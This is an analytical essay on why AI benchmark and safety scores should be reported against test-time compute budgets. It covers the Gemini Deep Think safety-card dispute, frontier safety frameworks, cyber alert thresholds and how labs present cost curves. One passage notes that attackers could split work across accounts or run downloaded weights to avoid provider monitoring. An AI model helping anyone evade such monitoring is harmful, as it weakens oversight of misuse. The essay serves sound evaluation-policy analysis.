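In AISI's illustration, where success rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, the model would cross a 20% alert threshold at about 14 million tokens. With caching and the UT Austin prices, an attempt that long costs about $8. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would have missed a success rate that almost anyone could afford to reach, so the problem can arise at budgets far smaller than a state's.

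Retries make the 5% even harder to interpret. An attacker with 50 million tokens could make 25 attempts of 2 million each. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. Retrying would not help, however, if the model always solves the same one task in 20. A safety report therefore needs to show how the successes are spread across tasks, how many attempts the evaluators allowed, and the budget for each attempt.

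There is far less evidence for the top of Brown's range. AISI's illustration covers a 25-fold increase in the budget, but $10 million is 100,000 times as much as $100. At the UT Austin prices, $10 million would buy about 18 trillion tokens, while the evidence that cyber scores keep rising comes from runs of about 100 million tokens. A model might do far more with $10 million than with $100, or it might stop improving at $5,000.

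### The Gemini 3 Deep Think dispute

In February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode that uses extra test-time compute on hard problems. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reported scores of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, and a rating of 3455 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Google made the mode available to subscribers of its Ultra plan and, through an early-access programme, to selected researchers, engineers and companies. The announcement included no safety results, and Google did not accompany it with a model card, the document in which it reports a model's tests and limitations.

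Google had done more to evaluate the safety of an earlier version of Deep Think. According to The Decoder, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) described a full safety review prompted by "exceptional differences" from earlier models. For the next generation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) listed Deep Think as "an optional setting" of the main model.

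The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, asked whether there was a system card somewhere and wrote that, given the "dramatic jump in capabilities", it "seems nuts if they just didn't do one". Calvin also complained of "really bad incentives" if companies that publish nothing escape the scrutiny that more open companies receive. After correcting an initial statement, Google argued that its safety policy did not technically require new tests for the upgrade, but said it had run some anyway and would share them soon. Mowshowitz found the argument and the delay unacceptable.

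Brown replied that the critics were "missing the point". He wrote that anyone willing to build a scaffold that used even more compute could already get abilities well beyond Deep Think's. He thought Google should have measured what the underlying model could do with, say, $1,000 of compute and a really good scaffold. If laboratories did this routinely, releasing Deep Think would probably have made no meaningful difference to safety, "other than making good scaffolds more easily available to casual users."

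The Deep Think upgrade turned out to run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model that Google released shortly afterwards. Brown had assumed in his reply that it was the existing Gemini 3 Pro with more compute, as Mowshowitz had too. Outsiders couldn't have built the same system, because they didn't have the new model yet. That model also seems to account for most of the improvement. Without Deep Think, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's score, and Deep Think added only 7.5 points.

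The reply would have been incomplete even if the model had been the same. Mowshowitz points out that if outsiders could build an equally good scaffold, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with one when it first released the model, and other laboratories should do the same with their models. If outsiders couldn't, Google needed to test its scaffold separately. Mowshowitz also argues that much of the difficulty of using more compute is working out how to do it, so a product that lets anyone turn $1,000 into $1,000 worth of useful reasoning gives malicious users a new capability. Brown had conceded roughly this in his remark about casual users, though he gave it much less weight.

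Google published its results later that month in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It evaluated the model mainly in Deep Think mode and found that the model reached none of the critical capability levels. In cybersecurity, where the model had passed the alert threshold, Google tested it both with and without Deep Think. The model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it, "accounting for inference costs", and even at high levels of inference the results did not suggest greater capability.

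This is the kind of equal-cost comparison Brown asks for, and it didn't support the worry that more compute would uncover a hidden danger. A mode that raised scores on abstract puzzles didn't improve results in hacking. But the card doesn't quantify the "high levels of inference" or give the scores, so nobody outside Google can tell whether the test ended at $50 or $5,000. It also doesn't show whether a scaffold designed for hacking would have done better than a general reasoning mode.

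### What developers have committed themselves to

Google revised its policy two months after the dispute. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its evaluations, to assess the systems that people are likely to build with the model. The framework does not specify an amount of test-time compute in tokens, dollars or hours. What counts as appropriate depends on the threat, and some of Google's thresholds are more specific than others about who poses the threat or what the work may cost.

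| Google's critical capability level | Resources or costs in the definition |
|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks | None |
| Harmful manipulation | None |
| Accelerating AI research | None |
| Automating AI research | All-inclusive costs roughly comparable to those of a Google research team |

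For biological weapons, this wording seems to rule out testing at $10 million per task, since an actor with that much to spend has more than low to medium resources. The cyber threshold doesn't limit the actor's resources. Google does mention that well-resourced states might be interested in a model at that level, but only to explain how securely developers should store the model.

The last row shows that a threshold can include a budget. If a team of ten researchers costs $5 million a year (an invented figure), an AI system that can do all their work for about $5 million has reached the threshold, and one that needs $50 million has not. To test this directly, Google would have to spend millions of dollars running the system. For its thresholds on AI research, it can instead use evidence of how much its own models are speeding up its work. It argues that nobody else is likely to put much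 more effort into such research than Google does. For other risks, it says outsiders may work much harder than its testers to draw out an ability, so it concludes that those evaluations should be conservative.

The framework also requires Google to fully assess a new version of a model if it is materially more capable and if this could undermine the case that the risks are acceptable. Google looks for such changes when it completes a round of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. A better scaffold or a longer thinking mode involves no training, so either could raise a model's abilities considerably without triggering that check. The Deep Think upgrade used a new model, but the next upgrade might not.

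The safety buffer protects against progress between rounds of tests, but a user can also get closer to the threshold by spending more on the same model. On the UK institute's cyber tasks, raising the token budget twentyfold lengthened the best models' time horizon about as much as 13 months of new releases would at the earlier rate of one doubling every 4.7 months. The longer horizons have wide margins of error, but extra spending could use up a few months' buffer on the day a model is released.

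In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical level. OpenAI had published a separate governance framework in May explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. How the Preparedness Framework treats budgets therefore matters for OpenAI's legal compliance as well as its voluntary commitments. OpenAI also wants to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, or evidence-based arguments about risk, as a goal OpenAI has not yet reached. A safety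 case would be a natural place to state the largest budget at which its conclusion holds.

Laws that rely on training compute have a more basic version of the problem. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, and a 2023 US executive order used 10²⁶. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argues that test-time compute could break this approach, and offers a rule of thumb:

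effective powers of ten = powers of ten in training + 0.7 × powers of ten in extra test-time compute.

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is well below both thresholds. With 10,000 times the usual test-time compute, it would perform like a model trained with about 10²⁷ operations, which is above both. Ord notes that many scaffolds plateau before they can use that much, although OpenAI had already shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

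Adding test-time compute to the legal threshold wouldn't easily fix this. Ord writes that the existing rules single out dangerous objects, while a combined threshold would depend on how each person uses the model. He tentatively suggests a lower training threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Capability thresholds avoid part of this difficulty because they depend on what a model can do, but an evaluator still has to decide whose use of the model to imitate.

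### Who would spend the money?

The simplest objection to Brown is that high cost protects us. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues that a terrorist group that stole a frontier model would struggle to find the money or hardware to get much out of it. Ord makes a similar point about models whose weights anyone can download, since whoever runs them has to pay for the reasoning. A company selling access can also watch its largest customers, and should notice a $10 million project more easily than a $10 one.

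States and wealthy criminals can get past the first barrier, and an attacker can avoid some of the monitoring by splitting the work among accounts or running a downloaded model. The cost of finding a method of attack also does little to limit who uses it once someone has found it. If one group spends $10 million to find a way into a widely used program, a thousand others can use the method for almost nothing.

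But a state could also spend $10 million on experts. At $150 an hour, the wage METR used for its NanoGPT estimates, that buys about 67,000 hours of skilled work, or about 33 working years. Google defines its misuse thresholds by the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. By that standard, showing that a model can do something terrible for $10 million isn't enough, because a team of experts might have done the same for that money. The model adds harm if it does the work better, faster or more secretly than those experts, or if the state can't recruit them. An evaluation at a very large budget should therefore include an estimate of what people could do with the same money.

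Low-budget tests are also useful because they show what ordinary users can do. Few people will ever build an elaborate scaffold, so a score at $10 describes most users better than a score at $10 million. But low-budget scores are a weaker guide to total harm, which depends disproportionately on the most determined users because one successful attack can do more damage than a million failed ones. Ordinary use also changes when a company makes an expensive method available at the press of a button, as Google did with Deep Think. Evaluators can report results at both low and high budgets.

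Some harms, such as those from biological weapons, depend less on computation than on laboratory work. A model can't culture a pathogen by thinking for longer, and a person with perfect instructions would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think and found that the model could give highly accurate and actionable information about such weapons, but not sufficiently complete and detailed instructions for the critical stages.

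It isn't clear whether more compute would help much with that. A longer run might fill gaps in a plan if the missing steps follow from published knowledge, but it might do nothing if they depend on unpublished results. None of the seven benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues ran at large budgets tested work on biological weapons, and scores on HealthBench, the closest to biology, barely improved. Brown's argument is therefore much better supported for cyberattacks, where an agent can carry out the whole task on a computer and check whether it worked.

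Falling prices support Brown's case, because an expensive test today gives early warning of what many people will later be able to afford. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues measured, a price of $10 million would take about four to six years to fall to $1,000, so the test would give that much warning. The warning would shrink to 8 to 12 months if costs fell tenfold with each release, the low end of Brown's guess on the No Priors podcast.

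But most of the decline in cost comes from new models, and laboratories will test those too. If only hardware gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year, a $10 million task on an existing model will still cost about $3.6 million after three years, unless somebody finds a much better scaffold. A laboratory could reasonably argue that it will detect a dangerous capability when a new model makes it cheap to use. But it would then discover the capability just before release, with little time to build safeguards or warn the people who have to repair vulnerable systems, so an expensive test is most valuable when defences take a long time to prepare.

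No laboratory could run every test at a state's budget. Running the UK institute's 71 capture-the-flag exercises five times each takes 355 attempts, which would cost $35,500 at $100 per attempt, $355,000 at the $1,000 Brown suggested in February, and $3.55 billion at $10 million. It would be more practical for evaluators to use a moderate budget for the whole set and very large budgets only for a few tasks that closely resemble the feared attack. They could then use the cheaper runs to project how the model would perform on the other tasks with a very large budget, though those projections would be uncertain.

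### A test that takes a year

Spending more money to run more agents can't always make one agent finish sooner. The No Priors interviewer cited Brown's point, from his essay, that the only way to truly evaluate an agent on some very long tasks might be to run it for a year. At OpenAI's pace of releases, four to six newer models would come out before such a test ended. Laboratories could delay their releases, but Brown said competition pushes them not to.

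When OpenAI introduced a command that lets a model pursue a goal without further prompting, some users started jobs that ran for more than a week. Brown says people didn't realise how important the command was until those jobs had finished.

A test of whether a model can do a year of human work might take a few days, because agents can work much faster than people. Opus 4.7, for example, did weeks of human work on MirrorCode in 14 hours. Many worrying tasks, such as finding flaws in a large program, also divide well among agents, so evaluators can spend more money to finish sooner.

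This doesn't help when the delay comes from outside the model. An agent that runs a business, waits for experiments or gains somebody's trust can't go faster than the events it depends on. The same is true if evaluators want to know whether an agent's behaviour changes as it accumulates months of memories and instructions. They could simulate the months in a few days, but they would be relying on the simulation to include whatever would cause the change.

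An attacker who needs a six-month run to cause harm also has to wait six months after release, though, and a laboratory that starts its own run when training ends will be ahead of anyone outside who starts later with the same method and budget. If the model is offered only through the company's servers, the laboratory can keep testing after release and add restrictions if the long run reveals something dangerous. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sandboxes during research, monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse after release. The lead is less useful for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back. It also disappears if an attacker has enough money to split the work among thousands of agents and finish before the laboratory does.

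## Why single scores persist and who reports curves

Drawing a curve for an ordinary benchmark is far easier than running a safety test for six months. The researchers Brown talked to agreed that scores need a compute axis, yet laboratories still publish grids of single scores. On No Priors, Brown called this a "bad equilibrium" in which readers expect the grid because every laboratory publishes it, so no laboratory wants to be the first to stop. He hoped that saying so openly would get everyone to switch together.

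That explains why laboratories keep the grid, but not why they leave out the curves. They can publish both, as OpenAI did when it announced o1 in 2024.

### Cost, legibility and self-interest

Curves cost more to produce than single scores, and at very large budgets the cost is prohibitive. The newsletter Signal to Noise quotes Brown's estimate from early 2026 that measuring a model at $1 million of inference per query could cost billions of dollars per release, because a benchmark may need dozens of queries on each of hundreds of problems. For example, 25 queries on each of 200 problems would cost $5 billion.

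Over the range that evaluators already cover, the extra cost is much smaller. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six effort settings with two scaffolds, and the twelve runs cost about $358,500, compared with $26,098 for a single run at maximum effort with the standard scaffold. The difference matters to a nonprofit, but hardly to OpenAI. Cognition already pays to run every model at every effort setting on FrontierCode, but headlines only the best result.

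Curves are also harder to read and reuse. The grid on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page covers 14 benchmarks and five models. Showing the same results as curves would take 14 charts with up to five lines each, and a journalist couldn't quote a curve in a sentence. When Anthropic published charts for Claude Opus 5, the software company Vellum pointed out that they were images rather than readable comparison tables. Without a table under each chart, anyone who wants the numbers has to estimate them from the picture or repeat Anthropic's own summary.

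A laboratory might also withhold a curve because the curve makes its model look worse. This is difficult to test because outsiders don't see unpublished charts, but companies seem to talk about cost most when it favours them. Anthropic marketed Opus 5 as nearly as capable as Claude Fable 5 at half the price, and included many charts of cost per task in the announcement. For Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model, the product page gives scores at the highest available effort. This difference could also reflect what each model's buyers care about.

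According to The Decoder, Anthropic's prompting guide for Opus 5 recommends broad use of the low and medium effort settings, and higher effort can cost more and perform worse. The usual grid of benchmark scores reports the highest setting, so a customer who follows that advice would find no score for the settings they use.

### What OpenAI gains from a compute axis

Brown works for OpenAI, and his essay's leading example is an OpenAI model that looks better once readers take tokens into account. Plotting scores against cost or tokens has continued to favor the company. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. But OpenAI's models made up most of the Pareto frontier for score against cost per task, and Fable 5.2 was the only non-OpenAI model on the frontier for score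 against output tokens.

Brown's interest doesn't make the argument wrong. The evidence that scores depend on the budget comes largely from the UK AI Security Institute, and ByteDance's researchers found GPT-5.5 well ahead of GPT-5.4 at equal running times. His interest is a better reason to be careful about the choice of example and axis, because GPT-5.5's lead is larger at equal tokens than at equal cost.

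Some of Brown's recommendations, particularly safety tests at large budgets, would also be expensive for OpenAI. And a full curve can hurt the company that publishes it, because it would show if a rival's model scored higher than OpenAI's at every budget or kept improving after OpenAI's had stopped.

### Lines, points and frontiers

ARC Prize comes closest to what Brown wants. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and connects each model's points at different reasoning levels. According to ARC Prize, these lines typically level off as thinking time increases. ARC Prize has also used the alternative, a fixed budget. Entrants in its Kaggle competition had $50 of compute for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task, according to the chart's notes.

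Testers choose an effort setting and find out the cost afterwards, so a line through the results at different settings isn't quite a performance curve. The line can look odd, as it does for GPT-6 Astra with the standard scaffold.

| Effort setting | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 |
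| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 |

From medium effort upwards, the score rises as the cost falls, probably because a model that thinks harder about each move needs fewer moves, so the whole game costs less. A curve of score against budget would show the best score available at or below each cost. The maximum setting was both the cheapest and the best, so the other five points would disappear and the curve would be a single step at $26,098.

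Artificial Analysis also tests effort settings separately. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model's Elo rating on AA-Briefcase, an office-work benchmark, was 1606 at high effort, 1693 at xhigh and 1720 at max. Moving from high to xhigh added 87 points, while moving from xhigh to max added 27. At max, a task cost $17.79, compared with $22.30 for Fable 5, which was rated 1574. Testing each setting gives readers several points per model, but the extra entries take up a lot of space in a ranking. The *GPT-6 Astra* page on Artificial Analysis lists that one release as five models.

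Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) gives one score and one cost for each agent and model pair. Its page for *Claude Code*, Anthropic's coding agent, lists four results on the hard version of CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the findings of published papers. The agent scored 77.78% for $87.16 with Opus 4.5 and 62.22% for $68.33 with Sonnet 4.5. Of these two, HAL marks only the Opus 4.5 result as on the Pareto frontier.

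These two points don't show how Sonnet 4.5 would have done with another $19. It might have closed some of the gap, or it might have stopped improving well before $68. Only a curve for each model can show whether one is better at equal cost or was merely run for longer. (Sometimes the points are enough. Opus 4.1 scored 42.22% for $331.79, so it did worse than Opus 4.5 at almost four times the cost.)

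FrontierCode's headline number leaves out the most information from the test. Lu and colleagues mentioned GPT-5.5's lower token use only in the text, and other sites copy just the headline number. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page charts only each model's best score across effort settings, although its data export includes the setting and the scaffold. The models ran in different scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so even scores at the same effort setting may not be comparable.

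### Model announcements since June 2026

Before Brown's essay, laboratories conventionally reported scores from maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI disclosed in December 2025 that it had done so for GPT-5.2, and Anthropic and Google did the same, according to TBPN Digest (2025). Later announcements from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep this convention and add some information about cost.

| Model | How the company presents scores | What it gives about compute |
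|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Charts of performance across effort settings | Cost per task |
| GPT-6 Astra | Grid with the best score at any effort | Minutes per task on one benchmark, and some turn and time limits |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Scores at max effort, with exceptions | Effort setting |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Grid at the highest available effort, with exceptions | Effort setting |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Scores paired with relative costs | Cost as a fraction of another model's |

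Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* went furthest. It compares whole curves on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and reports that Opus 5 beat every other model at any given cost and passed Fable 5's best result for just over a third of the cost. A footnote to one of the charts names the scaffold and says that each score is an average over five attempts per task. Anthropic had already moved a little in this direction at the launch of Fable 5, when it wrote that the model led FrontierCode "even at medium effort".

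Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 at max effort except where noted, such as on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it used xhigh. In the FrontierCode row of the Fable 5.2 grid, Fable scored 49.1% at xhigh effort and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium. Those may well be each model's best settings, but the row doesn't include token counts or costs, so readers can't tell how many tokens or how much money either score required.

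OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* appeared three months after the essay and still has long grids of scores, each "the maximum at any effort". It includes one good comparison by time. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Astra was faster and scored higher, so one point per model is enough to show an improvement.

Two other rows show that unequal conditions can exaggerate a new model's lead as well as hide it. On a test of writing exploits for recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the grid lists Astra at 39.0% and Sol at 5.5%. According to a footnote, the benchmark's limit of 300 turns lowered Sol's score, and Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is 7 times Sol's score in the grid and 3.4 times the higher figure.

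On ARC-AGI-3, the grid lists Astra at 99.9% and Sol at 7.8%, but only Astra had the memory features that OpenAI recommends. With those features, Sol had reached 38.3% on the public games, so Astra's real lead is large but well under 92 points. OpenAI discloses Astra's settings in a footnote, but a reader who looks only at the row would miss the mismatch. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* passed on a similar warning about models with different configurations.

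By November, OpenAI was giving cost much more prominence, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens by promising better results with fewer output tokens. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists several scores with costs attached. The new Astra scored 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of scientific work for less than a third of the cost. The cheaper Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 for about a fifth of the cost. A score with its cost is more informative than a score alone, but it gives only one point on a model's curve.

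### How much credit the essay deserves

Laboratories have moved some way towards Brown's first recommendation, that they publish curves. Anthropic did so for one major release, and OpenAI now advertises cost next to scores, but both still publish grids of single scores. There are more examples of his second recommendation, that benchmarks set a budget or report results across a range of budgets. FrontierML reports results at $10, $50 and $200, and Epoch AI caps attempts on MirrorCode by both time and tokens.

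Much of this began before June 2026. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that evaluators should plot agents' accuracy against cost. When ARC Prize tested o3 at the end of that year, it required any reported result to include efficiency. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3's 75.7% score took first place on the public leaderboard because the run cost less than $10,000, and lists the more expensive 87.5% separately. HAL followed in 2025.

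On May 29, ten days before Brown's essay compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4, Fabisevich described a chart of both models and complained that people make sweeping judgements from a single number. Brown had already given a talk on the subject in April, so either could have influenced the other.

The clearest sign of the essay's influence is in METR's July note on measures of ability, which cites Brown, along with Kapoor and colleagues, for criticism of the usual score at a fixed expenditure (METR, 2026). Anthropic published its Opus 5 charts the same day, but it had its own commercial reason to emphasise cost. The essay probably made an existing idea better known. There is little sign that it changed practice at laboratories, including the one where Brown works.

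### How to make a curve flattering

A developer can also mislead readers with a curve, most simply by choosing where it starts and ends. If two models' curves cross at 100 million tokens, the company whose model leads at small budgets can stop the chart at 50 million. Reasonable rules can have a similar effect. The notes on ARC Prize's leaderboard limit it to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and applying this limit strictly would remove all twelve of GPT-6 Astra's runs, the cheapest of which cost $17,332.

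Reporting the best of several settings adds a smaller upward bias, because the highest score is often partly luck. Suppose a model's true score is 50% at each of five effort settings, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the five will average about 52.3%. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from the high setting, while the max setting scored 98.6%. That difference may be real, but it could also be partly luck.

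When the axis is in dollars, a company can improve its curve by cutting its prices. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra for fresh input and output, and 60% less for cached input. For the 50-million-token run used earlier to reconstruct AISI's costs, with 96% of the input cached, these cuts lower the bill from about $92 to $55, or 41%, without any change in the model's behaviour. If OpenAI's agents used a similar mix of tokens, the new model would also have to use at most about 56% as many tokens to bring the cost below a third of the old level. Buyers benefit from both lower prices and lower token use, but only the lower token use is an improvement in the model.

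The most striking of OpenAI's cost comparisons is hard to interpret for the same reason. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points more than Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. Yet both models charge $8 per million tokens of fresh input and $40 per million of output, and Fable's cached input is cheaper. If both used the same mix of tokens, Fable must have used about 24 times as many. That may be what happened, but a different scaffold, effort setting or use of the cache could explain part of the gap. OpenAI also noted that Fable's results exclude nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

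Anthropic's safeguards pass some requests from Opus 5 and Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8, and Anthropic counted those answers in one of its charts for Opus 5. The older model may be cheaper and less capable, which would affect both axes, so a chart should state how many tasks it handled. How expensive a model looks also depends on which models it is compared with. Anthropic stressed that Opus 5 costs less per task than Fable 5, while *Claude Debuts Another Opus* adds that Opus 5 costs more than most other models.

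A developer could prevent most of this by fixing the range of budgets before testing, using it for every model on the chart, and publishing a table of all the runs. The table would include the settings that did worse, the number of attempts, the number of tokens of each kind, and any tasks the developer excluded or passed to another model. Readers could then redraw the curve with another axis or price list. They still wouldn't know which charts the developer chose not to publish, so it also helps if organisations such as ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis run the same benchmarks on every company's models.
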